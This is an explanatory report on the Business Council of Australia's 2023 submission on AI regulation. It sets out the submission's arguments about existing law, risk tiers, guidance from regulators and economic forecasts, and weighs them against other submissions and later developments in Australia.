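# The Business Council of Australia's 2023 submission on AI regulation

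## What the Business Council was asked and what it answered

The Business Council of Australia (BCA) is a lobby group that represents many of Australia's largest companies through their chief executives. In August 2023 it sent the federal industry department a ten-page submission on how the country should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), has the same title as the discussion paper in which the department had asked for views two months earlier. The BCA argued that existing law already applies to AI, that businesses mainly lacked guidance from regulators on how it applies, and that premature rules would reduce investment and productivity in Australia. The dispute over new rules continued for years. In November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies, according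 to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026).

### The organisation

The Business Council of Australia was formed in 1983, when two older business groups merged after Prime Minister Bob Hawke called on business to organise itself better. It now has more than 120 member companies, according to its *Who we are* page, and chief executives chair the committees that settle its policy. Its *Membership* page describes membership as suited to the chief executives of the largest companies and subject to the board's discretion.

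The Business Council of Australia (BCA) speaks for companies that sell AI or the computing behind it, as well as for a much larger group that buys AI, including banks, miners and retailers. Its board in January 2026 included the heads of Google Australia, the telecoms company Telstra and the data-centre company AirTrunk. That board sat more than two years after the submission, so it is no evidence of who shaped the text. But Amazon and the software company Atlassian were already among the BCA's funders in 2022–23, according to *A tangled web of donations and grants* (Szumer, 2024), an article for a news site critical of the BCA.

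The BCA's revenue was A$13 million in 2022–23, the sixth-highest figure found in *Trade associations* (Browne 2024), a study of 20 business lobbies for the Australia Institute think tank. The Australian Industry Group had A$68 million and the Minerals Council A$21 million. Browne cautions that such groups have influence well beyond their revenue because they represent whole sectors. Public money is a small part of the BCA's income. Szumer counted A$295,000 in 2022–23 from the foreign affairs department, for business forums with India and New Zealand.

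The BCA has also taken part in electoral politics. It was a registered political campaigner in 2018–19, a status that requires an organisation to file annual financial returns. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Compliance Review Report* (2021) gives its receipts for that year as A$13.8 million after corrections. The AI submission closely follows the BCA's 2023–24 policy platform, which, on the Business Council of Australia's *About* page, called for regulation that "makes it easier to do business and meets community expectations".

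### The discussion paper

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, released the discussion paper on 1 June 2023. In the press release, *Safe and responsible AI*, he accepted that Australia already had some safeguards and asked whether they were fit for purpose. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first set a deadline of 26 July, then extended it to 4 August. It received 510 submissions, according to its *Published responses* page.

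The department asked 20 questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reproduces in full in *Mind the Gap*. Among other things, it asked which AI risks existing regulation fails to cover and whether the government should ban some uses outright. It also asked whether rules should bind developers of AI, the organisations that deploy it, or both, and whether a risk-based approach should be voluntary or compulsory. The department defined its subject broadly, to include simple rule-based software as well as neural networks. It listed possible measures, from public education and voluntary codes to legislation, without choosing among them.

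The most concrete part was a draft framework that sorted uses of AI into three tiers. Mellis and Thomas (2023), in *An AI balancing act*, a summary for the law firm MinterEllison, give the tiers and their examples:

| Tier | Impact | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, general chatbots, automated business processes |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Loan assessments, hiring and staff evaluation, emergency-service chatbots |
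| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Robots for medical procedures, self-driving cars making real-time decisions |

An organisation would place its application in a tier and meet that tier's requirements, which would be stricter for higher-risk applications. The draft requirements were impact assessments, notices to users, human oversight, explanations of how the system works, staff training, and monitoring. Impact assessments would range from a basic self-assessment to a review by independent experts, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Calculated risk* (2023). The firm notes that the department modelled the tiers on the European Union's AI Act but left out the Act's top category, which covers uses banned as too dangerous, and asked about bans separately in the consultation.

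### Three legal ideas

Most of the argument since 2023 has been about three ideas. One is technology-neutral law, which forbids or requires conduct regardless of the tool someone uses. For example, anti-discrimination law forbids a bank to refuse a woman a loan because of her sex, whether a loan officer or an AI model makes the decision.

But the law helps the woman in the example only after the refusal, and she has to suspect discrimination, complain, and find the evidence. A preventive ("ex ante") duty would require the bank to test the model for bias before using it on anyone. The bank would be in breach if it skipped the test, even if the model turned out to be fair.

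Risk-based regulation scales such duties to the risk a system poses. There would be almost none for a spam filter, some for the loan model, and many for a surgical robot.

Whether a law is technology-neutral and whether it is preventive are separate questions that are easily confused. A law can be both, as with the requirement that the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medical products, enter most medical devices on its register before anyone may sell them, whether or not they contain software. Showing that existing law covers some AI harm therefore does not settle whether it acts soon enough. In January 2024, the Australian Government concluded in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) that existing laws probably do not do enough to prevent AI harms before they occur.

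### The submission and its five recommendations

The submission's full text survives because the BCA reused it. On 13 November 2023 its new chief executive, Bran Black, sent it to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry into AI as an attachment to a one-page letter, and the parliament published both. The Business Council of Australia's *Bran Black to take BCA reins* (2023) had announced his appointment on 11 August, a week after the federal consultation closed.

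The letter mostly repeats the submission, but it goes further on national consistency. In August the BCA said that state and territory governments hold many of the relevant powers and should work with the federal government towards consistent rules. In November Black told a state parliament that governments should, where possible, manage AI at the national level. This would appeal to a company operating nationwide, which would otherwise face up to eight sets of state and territory rules on top of the federal one.

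The submission opens with an overview and the recommendations, then describes how Australian firms use AI, sets out principles for regulating it, argues that existing laws apply, and ends with ways to fill the gaps. The Business Council of Australia made five recommendations:

1. The government should bring regulators, industry and academics together to build understanding of AI and write guidance on how existing law applies to it.
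2. If the government contemplates new regulation or legislation, the first steps should encourage organisations to disclose the governance and principles they have in place for their own use of AI.
3. Any new regulation must be risk-based and meet six further conditions.
4. The government should support innovation with measures such as regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which firms test products under relaxed or adapted rules) and AI articles in trade agreements.
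5. The government should work with business to prepare Australians for AI and other new technologies.

The BCA called the first of these urgent and gave it the most detail. It proposed "tiger teams", short-lived taskforces of regulators, industry experts and academics, each with a deadline for producing guidance in one sector. It suggested piloting the idea with the TGA, because the agency's guidance on software-based medical devices explicitly excluded AI. The BCA argued that industry should take part because regulators and policy agencies had little AI expertise of their own.

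That may well have been true in 2023, but it is awkward for companies to help write the official interpretation of the laws that bind them. The advocacy group Digital Rights Watch warned the same consultation against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees (Floreani, 2023, *Submission*). The BCA included academics in its taskforces, but not consumer groups or unions.

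### What the BCA opposed and what it accepted

The BCA's firmest objection was to a standalone AI Act covering the whole economy. It argued that the technologies and their uses are too varied for a single law, which would cover more than its drafters intended and overlap with existing rules. It also opposed a "cut and paste" of the EU's approach, though it counted the use of risk tiers among the positive lessons from Europe. And it objected to rules aimed at a technology rather than a harm, because such rules tie the law to the technology of the day. The BCA reasoned that if a harm is serious enough to legislate against, Parliament should legislate against it whether or not AI is involved.

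The BCA applied this reasoning to the proposal that organisations tell people when AI materially affects them. It predicted that users would soon ignore the notices, as they ignore cookie banners. It added that a flawed decision is flawed whether a person or a machine made it. The prediction is plausible, but the second point is weaker, because a person who does not know that a model rejected them has a harder time working out what went wrong. The Australian Government later recorded this concern from other submissions, which said that job applicants screened out by an opaque system may have little ability to understand or question the result.

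The BCA supported the principle of risk tiers but criticised the draft version. It could not see how training people to use spam filters or play chess against a computer would prevent any harm. It also complained that the draft put automated vehicles in the high-risk tier, although mines and farms had run them safely on private roads for years, and that requiring a human to intervene in a self-driving car defeats the purpose of the car. These are fair criticisms of a rough draft, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth point out that the department had conceded that human oversight could be too burdensome for AI running at scale. Floreani also backed a risk-based approach and found the draft too crude, but wanted binding rules and bans on some uses, including real-time facial recognition.

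The BCA's terms for accepting new rules are in the third recommendation. Besides being risk-based, a new rule must:

- follow established regulatory principles, with a clear case for action, proportionality and the greatest net benefit to society;
- address specific harms or outcomes, not the technology;
- deal with particular applications within each sector;
- be flexible enough to adapt as technology changes;
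- promote consistency across the Asia-Pacific region;
- avoid conflict with other legal requirements, such as those on privacy and cyber security.

Much of this is ordinary good practice, and the BCA took its regulatory principles from the government's Office of Impact Analysis. The first condition is more demanding, because it requires the government to show that its existing powers are insufficient before adding to them. This amounts to requiring a gap analysis (a review of which AI harms existing laws fail to cover) and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule.

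The last condition reflects a real difficulty, because a company can't check a model for bias against disabled people without knowing which people in its data are disabled, and privacy law restricts the collection of that information. The regional condition is less clear. The BCA presumably meant it to discourage onerous rules, but in 2023 China was already writing detailed AI regulations and South Korea was working on its own AI Act.

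### Disclosure on the modern slavery model

The second recommendation is the closest the BCA came to proposing something new in law. It suggested encouraging businesses to share their governance and principles for using AI, "similar to the model for modern slavery". The submission did not elaborate on the comparison, so what the recommendation means depends on how that model works.

Under the Modern Slavery Act 2018, organisations operating in Australia with annual revenue of at least A$100 million must give the federal government a statement every year. The statement must describe the organisation's operations and supply chains, the risks of forced labour and similar abuses in them, what the organisation has done about those risks, and how it assesses whether those actions work. The board or an equivalent body approves the statement, and the government publishes it on a public register.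 Because the duty is only to report, a company complies even if its statement honestly describes weak efforts.

The scheme had weak enforcement when the BCA held it up as a model. The Act set no fines for late, inadequate or missing statements. The minister could ask a company to explain itself or fix the problem, and could publish its name if it did not. Otherwise, the scheme relied on investors, customers and campaigners to read the statements and react. John McMillan reviewed the Act for the government and, in a report published in May 2023, found no hard evidence that it had yet brought meaningful change for people in modern slavery. He recommended penalties and a duty to actively look for abuses.

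An AI version of modern slavery reporting would have had some value, showing regulators at little cost which large companies had any AI governance. But nobody would have had to test a system before using it, and the recommendation covers only an organisation's "own use" of AI, which seems to leave out how developers build and check the models they sell. The BCA also wrote of "encouraging" disclosure, whereas modern slavery reporting is compulsory for large companies, so its version might have been weaker.

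### How far the shorthand holds

The BCA opposed a new economy-wide AI statute and new rules that single out AI as a technology. It wanted guidance first, and legislation only after someone had proved a need. But it supported risk-based regulation in principle, and it set terms on which it would accept new rules for particular uses of AI in particular sectors.

The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, also advised against a comprehensive AI Act but supported other legislation. Its response to the same discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, called for expanding existing statutes and adding new targeted ones where necessary, and considered a voluntary code insufficient. The BCA did not rule out such laws, but it did not ask for any. The department had asked directly which risks existing regulation misses, but the BCA named no harm that Australian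 law fails to cover and no statute that it wanted Parliament to amend.

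## The argument that existing law already covers AI

Few of the BCA's critics dispute that Australian law already applies to AI. They dispute what follows from that. The Business Council of Australia argued in four steps:

1. Australia regulates AI through "technology-neutral laws of general application".
2. Those laws deal with the problems that people attribute to generative AI (models that produce text, images or video).
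3. What companies, regulators and the public mainly lack is therefore an explanation of how the laws apply.
4. Regulators should write that explanation with industry and academics, and government should look for material gaps, before anyone adds new law.

Showing that existing law applies to AI isn't enough to establish the BCA's conclusion. A law can apply to a company's conduct and still permit it, punish it too lightly, or leave the victim unable to prove their case.

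The argument's first step is sound. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) describe two cases that support it in their submission to the same consultation for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The hotel-comparison site Trivago told customers it would help them find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. The Federal Court found in 2020 that Trivago had misled its customers, who overpaid by A$38 million, and the company had to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. In 2021 the privacy commissioner found that Clearview AI had broken Australian privacy law by collecting people's biometric information from the internet without consent for its facial recognition service. The authorities did not need an AI statute in either case, but they acted only after the harm had occurred.

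### Three groups of problems

The BCA sorted concerns about generative AI into three groups and named laws for each:

| Group | Examples the BCA gave | Laws the BCA named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Biased or improperly sourced data | Privacy Act; anti-discrimination law, for protected attributes |
| User queries | Deliberate attempts to generate offensive material | Work health and safety, abhorrent violent material and online safety laws; the criminal code |
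| Outputs | Disclosure of sensitive information; false statements | Privacy Act; data security obligations; consumer law |

The Business Council would leave some problems to individuals and organisations rather than the law, such as employees pasting confidential information into a chatbot. It would leave others to industry schemes, such as labels that record where a digital image came from.

The grouping is sensible, but the BCA gave each group only a sentence or so and did not check whether the laws it named cover the conduct in question. Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues (2023) looked more closely in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, written on behalf of a national research centre on automated decision-making, and found difficulties in all three groups.

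On training data, they wrote that privacy law gives very limited protection against companies aggregating personal data to train models, and that no law explicitly prohibits scraping data from websites. Anti-discrimination law also doesn't cover some people a biased model could harm, such as those who are simply poor. On user queries, they asked how rules that depend on a person's intent or awareness apply when a system generates or spreads material automatically. On outputs, they thought consumer guarantees probably bind a company that sells an AI app but not the developer of the underlying model, who may be the only one able to fix a fault.

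The BCA could reasonably defend waiting by arguing that most of these are open questions, which courts often settle by applying old law to new facts. Weatherall and colleagues themselves accepted that some of the laws might need only clearer guidelines. But neither point supports the BCA's claim that existing laws address each of these challenges.

### Whether the general laws are strong enough

The Consumer Policy Research Centre (2023), a think tank funded by the Victorian government, agreed in its submission that consumer law applies to AI, but complained that Australian consumer and privacy laws are very weak by international standards. It imagined a supermarket using AI to set individual prices from customers' online behaviour, so people on very low incomes who rarely shop online pay more for essentials. Australian law at the time did not prohibit this, because it had no general ban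 on unfair trading.

The centre also pointed to consumer guarantees, which entitle buyers to a refund, repair or replacement when a product is faulty. A court could order a company to provide the remedy it already owed, but could not fine it for refusing. Buyers therefore had to pursue companies themselves, which is already difficult with ordinary products such as fridges and is harder with algorithms. The centre also doubted that mandatory safety standards would arrive in time. In 2016 the competition regulator published a strategy on the danger of button batteries to children, but the mandatory standards did not come into effect until 2022.

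The BCA's best answer is that these are faults in general law that Parliament can fix without mentioning AI. The centre largely agreed. It wanted technology-neutral reform first, plus a few AI-specific rules, such as a requirement to label AI. Its criticism therefore only slightly weakens the BCA's objection to a standalone AI Act, but it considerably weakens the claim that guidance is what's missing.

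The BCA was also cautious about strengthening general law. The government was considering privacy rules for automated decisions after Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The BCA said it would be unhelpful for privacy law to move ahead of a whole-of-government approach, since a broad definition of automated decisions could cover almost any computerised service. The worry about definitions is fair, but a lobby group that wants to rely on general law to regulate AI should expect calls to strengthen that law.

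The consumer group CHOICE (2023) went further than the research centre. It also accepted that existing law applies to AI and urged regulators to use it, but argued that sector-by-sector rules give piecemeal protection and let companies design products to fall outside them. It asked for an economy-wide AI law that would ban some uses, and for an AI Commissioner who could seek civil and criminal penalties.

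The BCA has a stronger reply here, because companies can also design systems to fall outside an AI law. Weatherall and colleagues warned that a regime only for AI would encourage firms to argue that their systems "aren't AI", and said experience with a New South Wales framework suggested this. Robodebt ran on decades-old technology, so an AI-specific risk framework would not have covered it.

The Law Council favoured a "strengthened and precautionary approach" wherever evidence shows that existing laws are insufficient. The BCA could accept that condition, since it had asked for much the same evidence. The two differed mainly in what they expected the evidence to show. The Law Council was already prepared to see statutes widened and some new ones passed.

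### Why the Human Technology Institute wanted an AI Act

The BCA supported its claim that existing law already covers AI by citing *The State of AI Governance in Australia*, a report the Human Technology Institute published in May 2023. Three months later, the institute recommended an Australian AI Act. The citation was still fair on existing law, because the institute also says that existing legal duties apply to AI as they do to other technologies, and that technology-neutral law should be the default.

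The two part ways over whether applicable law is adequate law. The institute described several kinds of gap:

- the law may not cover a harm at all;
- a regulator may lack a power it needs, such as the power to demand information about how a system works;
- a lawful use of AI may cause harm serious enough to justify changing the law;
- the penalty may be too small to deter a breach that AI has made much larger.

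Guidance can't close any of these gaps. The institute would fill them with technology-neutral law where possible and use AI-specific law only where that fails, as it thought it did for facial recognition. It also drew a different lesson from the report the BCA had cited, reading its research as showing that voluntary, industry-led governance had been "unsystematic, unstrategic, and unequal to the task".

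The institute wanted a modest AI Act, a framework law that would define key terms, establish an independent AI Commissioner to advise government and business, and let the minister make detailed rules, for example on how companies check their systems. It rejected a single statute containing every legal duty on AI, and advised against copying the EU's text or structure. Most of the BCA's objections to a single AI Act are aimed at a much bigger law than the institute proposed.

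The BCA would object most to the rule-making power, which would let a minister impose duties on companies without a new Act, possibly before anyone had shown that those duties were needed. The institute itself recommended a gap analysis of the riskiest areas and admitted that it had no settled view on some questions. A cautious government could reasonably do that work before writing the framework.

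### An illustration: the rejected job applicant

Suppose a large company uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 job applications. The tool has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with gaps in their work history. It passes 360 of the 900 applicants without a disability (40%) and 15 of the 100 applicants with a disability (15%), because many in the second group had stopped work while ill. One of those rejected is a woman who took two years off for cancer treatment, and she receives a standard email.

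Several laws apply. The Disability Discrimination Act 1992 covers illness, including past illness, and forbids indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages people with a disability. Broadly, she would have to show that the company imposed a requirement, that her illness kept her from meeting it, and that it disadvantages people like her. The company would then have to show that the requirement was reasonable. The Fair Work Act 2009 also forbids employers to refuse someone a job because of a disability, and it makes the employer prove its reasons, though this employer could truthfully say that nobody there knew she had been ill. She could also ask for the personal information the company holds about her under the Privacy Act.

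So the BCA is right that the law covers her, but to rely on it she would have to find out that a tool screened her, that it penalised gaps, and that it passed far fewer people with disabilities. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act is due to require organisations to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate. This might tell her that a tool exists, but not how it assessed her.

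If she does suspect discrimination, she must first complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle complaints by conciliation. The other 84 rejected applicants with disabilities might never hear of a settlement. Weatherall and colleagues point out that a settlement may solve one person's problem, but it sets no precedent and can leave the system unchanged.

The BCA could correctly answer that someone rejected by a prejudiced human recruiter has the same trouble, and that a court can order the company to hand over documents. Software is easier to investigate than a recruiter in one respect, because an expert can rerun the same applications with the gaps removed. But someone has to get access to the software first, and a person with one rejection email has little reason to sue.

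A preventive duty would require the company, or the firm that sold it the tool, to compare the pass rates before the tool was used on real applicants. On finding pass rates of 40% and 15%, it would fix the tool, abandon it, or justify the difference. A regulator could ask for the test results without waiting for a complaint. The duty would not catch every bias, because a company can test badly or test for the wrong thing.

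Since December 2022 the Sex Discrimination Act has required employers to take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate sex discrimination at work, whatever its cause. Parliament could extend this duty to discrimination based on disability, race and age. The extended duty would not have to mention AI, so it would fit the BCA's preference for technology-neutral law, but it would still require new legislation.

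### Testing for bias without sensitive data

The test in the example works only if someone knows which applicants have a disability, and privacy law restricts the collection of that information. The BCA warned that the restrictions might tighten, since the government was considering 116 proposals to reform the Privacy Act. Even where a company may lawfully hold such data, the government expects it to hold as little as possible. Criminals have more places to steal medical records from when more companies store them to test software.

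This is the BCA submission's best practical point, though it is less absolute than it sounds. The Privacy Act generally allows an organisation to collect sensitive information it reasonably needs if the person consents, so a company could test its tool on paid volunteers. It could also submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether they show a gap for illness, which requires no real person's data. However, volunteers may not resemble real applicants, and invented pairs reveal only the biases the tester thought to look for.

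The trade-off also complicates the BCA's wider argument. Anti-discrimination law already applies to the screening tool, so a company has reason to test for bias whether or not Parliament passes an AI law. If privacy law prevents adequate testing, the two existing laws conflict, and a regulator can't issue guidance that allows what a statute forbids. Only Parliament could resolve the conflict, for example by narrowly permitting the use of sensitive data for bias tests under strict security.

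### Guidance and the medical devices regulator

The BCA wanted "tiger teams" to write guidance. As a precedent, it cited the guidance on AI in insurance pricing and underwriting that the Actuaries Institute and the Australian Human Rights Commission had written together.

The BCA proposed the TGA as the pilot partly because regulators approved a "locked" version of a device's algorithm and reassessed it when it changed. This process is a poor fit for software meant to improve with new data. The US regulator was consulting on a way to approve planned changes in advance. The TGA was working on AI guidance through an international forum of regulators, which the BCA thought too slow.

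The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the closest thing to a test of the BCA's third step, because it reports what a regulator found when it checked its own laws against AI. The TGA did not follow the BCA's model, however. It held consultation sessions and a public consultation in September and October 2024, and has a standing expert group on software and AI.

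Much of the report supports the BCA. The TGA found its legislation largely fit for purpose and information on how to apply it lacking. It also decided against separate legal requirements for particular types of AI. But it found faults in the law too:

- The statutory definition of "supply" needs review, because it may not properly cover software that people reach online.
- It is unclear whether the Act's offences, written for a "person", place responsibility correctly when an AI system produces the unlawful output.
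- An exemption for digital mental health tools is no longer appropriate and needs urgent review.
- The rules class software that predicts a patient's outcome as low risk, with no independent assessment before sale. The TGA left them alone for now but called for a future review.

The TGA also reported that some developers resisted the accountability that existing regulation requires. It said they told healthcare providers to check the software's outputs themselves, while limiting access to information about how it was trained and tested. One example was digital scribes, which turn a doctor's consultation into notes. Developers said these were not medical devices because they only summarise, but users reported that they frequently suggest diagnoses and treatments. The TGA concluded that scribes that do this need approval and that companies may be supplying them illegally. Guidance helps companies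 that want to know their duties, but for companies that resist them, the TGA planned to remove unapproved products from the market.

Regulators have since issued guidance. The TGA has explained when digital scribes count as medical devices, and in 2025 it began publishing a list of approved AI-enabled devices, according to Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software*. Mallesons' *New TGA guidance on the regulation of AI-based software medical devices* (2026) describes broader guidance from February 2026, which covers apps that detect melanoma and chatbots that triage patients. The privacy regulator also published two guides in October 2024, one on using commercial AI products and one on training generative models.

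In April 2026, Australia began consulting on the kind of advance approval that the BCA had admired in the United States. Under the TGA's draft, a manufacturer would describe its planned software changes, the limits on them, and the tests that each new version must pass. Once the TGA had approved the plan, the manufacturer could make those changes and simply notify the TGA. For example, a company could retrain software that detects eye disease on data from its first two years of use. It could not use a plan to change the software's intended purpose or its clinical decision logic, or to get approval for vague "future improvements". The draft is close to what the BCA had asked for almost three years earlier, though it came through the international forum that the BCA had considered too slow.

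### The Copyright Agency's use of the argument

The claim that existing law is enough can also be used against technology companies. The Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for writers, artists and publishers, opposed calls to loosen copyright law for AI developers. Its *Submission to ACCC Digital Platform Services Inquiry*, sent to the competition regulator in May 2024, quoted the BCA's passage on technology-neutral laws in response to the claim that copyright law is a "grey area" for AI.

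The agency inserted "including copyright" in brackets after "laws of general application". The BCA had mentioned copyright among the public's concerns about AI but had not named the Copyright Act among the laws that deal with training data. Still, the insertion is a fair reading, because copyright law is as general as the laws the BCA did name. It is also expensive for developers, who, according to Weatherall and colleagues, should generally get permission and pay a fee under current law when they copy protected works for training.

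The Business Council of Australia's later *Submission to Attorney-General’s Department’s consultation on copyright and AI* states that copyright law should apply to AI as it does to everything else, and that voluntary licensing should remain the basis of the system. The BCA also asks for legal certainty that developers may train on material they have lawfully accessed, unless the owner opts out. These positions are hard to reconcile, because copyright normally requires permission before a work is copied, and an opt-out would allow copying until the owner objects. The government has since said that it is not considering an exception for text and data mining, according to the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

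## The argument that new rules would cost investment and productivity

The BCA argues that even where existing law has gaps, filling them could cost the economy more than it is worth. Australia's productivity is weak, and AI could raise it if businesses invest. Businesses hold back investment when rules are unclear or too broad, and Australia may lose some of it permanently because businesses can take their money and products to other countries. The BCA therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone proposing a new rule.

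The argument starts from a real problem, Australia's weak productivity. The *Annual productivity bulletin 2026*, from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic research agency, reports that multifactor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) fell 0.5% in 2024–25, compared with average growth of 0.4% a year over 20 years. Shepparton News reported that labour productivity was slightly lower in 2026 than in March 2023. It is harder to say how much AI would raise productivity, and harder still to say how much of that gain new rules would prevent.

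### The A$115 billion forecast

The Business Council of Australia wrote three times in its submission that generative AI could add A$115 billion to the economy by 2030, but gave the estimate's low end, A$45 billion, only once. Its footnotes cite Microsoft's *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia's economy by 2030*. The council omitted that the figure is annual, as the title shows, and so understated the forecast.

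Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, a lobby group for technology companies, produced the forecast in *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023). The report gives three scenarios for 2030: A$45 billion a year if businesses adopt generative AI slowly, A$75 billion at a medium pace and A$115 billion at a fast one. The range equals 2–5% of the economy. The BCA preferred the most optimistic figure.

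The researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to help sort the tasks listed for each occupation in a US database. They concluded that generative AI could automate 22% of working hours and assist with another 22%. Using the spread of the internet in Australia as a guide, they assumed that businesses would apply generative AI to 13% to 33% of those hours by 2030. They also assumed that 93% of the automated hours would go into other work. For example, a worker who has 10% of their hours automated and spends nine-tenths of the freed time on other tasks would produce about 9% more per hour. The researchers valued the better quality of assisted work at a 20% wage premium, and added a smaller amount for new products that Australian firms might sell.

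This is a fair way to get a rough number, but changing only the assumed pace of adoption shifts the result by A$70 billion. The researchers also assumed that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as GPT-4, a level newer models passed long ago, so the gains could be larger. But they did not subtract what businesses would spend on buying the tools and making them work. Both authors had an interest in a high estimate, since Microsoft sells generative AI and the Tech Council represents technology companies.

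The bigger problem for the BCA's argument is that the model does not include regulation. The researchers listed uncertain rules among the obstacles to adoption, along with low public trust and a lack of skills, but they did not estimate the effect of any of them. A rule that moved Australia from the fast scenario to the slow one would cost A$70 billion a year, but nothing in the forecast suggests that the 2023 discussion paper's risk tiers would have done so.

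Supporters of regulation used the forecast too. Husic (2024), in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, quoted its range of A$45–115 billion a year when he proposed mandatory guardrails. He argued that more people needed to use AI, and that this required building trust.

OpenAI also promised economic gains of A$115 billion a year by 2030 in its 2025 policy proposals for Australia. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, called the evidence thin in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025). Gal cited research in which about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for less than 5% of work hours, and argued that the full economic effect could take decades to appear.

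### Black's figures in 2026

In July 2026 Bran Black told journalists that estimates of AI's benefits included a 4% increase in GDP, or about A$100 billion "over the course of the coming years". The transcript, the Business Council of Australia's *Doorstop at the University of Sydney*, gives no source. The most likely source is the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The commission found studies with estimates of AI's effect on multifactor productivity ranging from 0.5% to 13% over a decade, and judged a gain above 2.3% likely. It used a "back of the envelope" calculation to convert this to 4.3% higher labour productivity and A$116 billion of extra GDP. Cyber Daily reported that the commission's chair, Danielle Wood, has rounded the labour productivity figure to 4%.

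The A$116 billion is more likely to be the annual gain at the end of the decade than a running total, because it equals 4.3% of Australia's GDP of about A$2.7 trillion. Black and the commission, however, both describe it as arriving over a period, which suggests a total. EY's *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia* gives a similar range of A$95–116 billion by 2036. The Tech Council's top figure therefore looks plausible in size but several years too early.

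Black also said that regulation costs Australia A$160 billion a year. The figure comes from *$160 billion and counting* (2025), which the economics consultancy Mandala wrote for the Australian Institute of Company Directors. It estimates what businesses spend on complying with all federal regulation, not just AI rules. Mandala averaged the results of three methods, two of which scale up a government estimate of A$65 billion for 2013. If compliance costs had kept their 2013 share of GDP, they would have reached A$113 billion. The BCA's own 2025 estimate was similar, at more than A$110 billion, according to The Nightly's *Business calls on Government to target cost of red tape*.

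The A$160 billion also leaves out the benefits of regulation. It includes the cost of a bank's checks for money laundering, for example, but not the value of preventing crime. The figure therefore can't show whether Australia has too much regulation overall, let alone whether a particular AI rule would be worth having.

### Uncertainty and competition for capital

There is less evidence that regulation reduces investment in Australia. Mandala compared 19 industries between 2010 and 2024 and found that a rise of 0.1 percentage points in compliance workers' share of the workforce was associated with 2.3% lower growth in investment. The causation could partly run the other way. When a company finishes building a mine, its investment falls and the construction crews leave, but the compliance staff stay, so they make up a larger share of the workforce.

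Several companies told the Productivity Commission that uncertainty about AI rules made businesses cautious. The Australian Information Industry Association, a technology lobby group, described a "wait-and-see" effect. The software company MYOB wanted to know what would happen to the proposed guardrails and who in the supply chain would be liable. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but said a lack of clear rules also creates risks.

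These companies have an interest in light regulation, but their account is plausible. The uncertainty they describe is mainly a reason for the government to decide quickly. The government could end it by ruling out new AI laws or by passing one, but a long review of gaps in existing law, which the BCA wanted first, would prolong it.

The commission found that Australian businesses seemed to be adopting AI more slowly than their international peers, but it was unsure how much policy contributed to this. In early 2025, 82% of firms with 200–500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33% of firms with fewer than five. Both groups faced the same uncertainty about future AI rules, so something else probably explains most of the difference.

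Black cited AirTrunk's A$42 billion commitment to data centres in India as evidence of international competition. But the location of a data centre depends heavily on power, water and planning approval, and in the same interview Black specifically complained about proposed energy and water requirements. A rule on how Australian employers use AI could apply to those employers whether the computers were in Sydney or Mumbai.

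### The European evidence

The BCA warned that regulating technology had already done serious harm in the EU. Its main evidence was a review of research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. According to the BCA, the GDPR had reduced innovation, competition and jobs, with "only marginal or short-lived benefits to citizens".

Johnson's review, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022), collects other economists' findings, so it has no single sample or headline result. In the abstract of a 2023 revision, Johnson wrote that the literature had "largely—though not universally" documented harms to firms, including to competition and innovation. That supports much of what the BCA said about costs. Johnson was more cautious than the BCA about benefits, describing consumer welfare as elusive and noting some objective improvements in privacy.

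Johnson also warned that a suitable control group is hard to find. The GDPR covers the whole EU and many foreign companies that serve Europeans. If American firms also bore its costs, comparing Europe with the United States understates the harm. If investors moved money from Europe to America, the same comparison overstates the harm, because the control group gained the investment that Europe lost.

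The Productivity Commission reviewed newer studies in 2025 and reached a conclusion close to the BCA's. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and technology venture investment fell by 24%, both relative to the United States. Another study found that the number of new apps entering the global market halved. The commission noted that most of this evidence is short-term, so the effects may have faded as firms adapted.

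The GDPR therefore probably did reduce some kinds of innovation. But it regulates personal data whatever technology a company uses, so it is the kind of technology-neutral law that the BCA prefers. Its record is a good reason to keep compliance costs low in any new law, but it does not show that AI-specific rules are worse than general ones.

On the EU's AI Act, the BCA cited the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI. The survey covered more than 100 AI companies, mostly startups, and 15 venture capital firms. The KI Bundesverband, Germany's AI industry association, reported that 73% of the investors (11 of 15) expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive.

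The survey also found that 33–50% of the startups' AI systems would count as high-risk and so face the Act's heavier duties. The lawyer Whittaker points out in *EU AI Act* that the European Commission had assumed 5–15%. The survey's figure is more useful than the investors' predictions because the startups knew their own products. *Risky Business Safe Bets*, published later by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, also found more high-risk startups than people commonly assume. A government that underestimates how many systems a rule covers will also underestimate the rule's cost.

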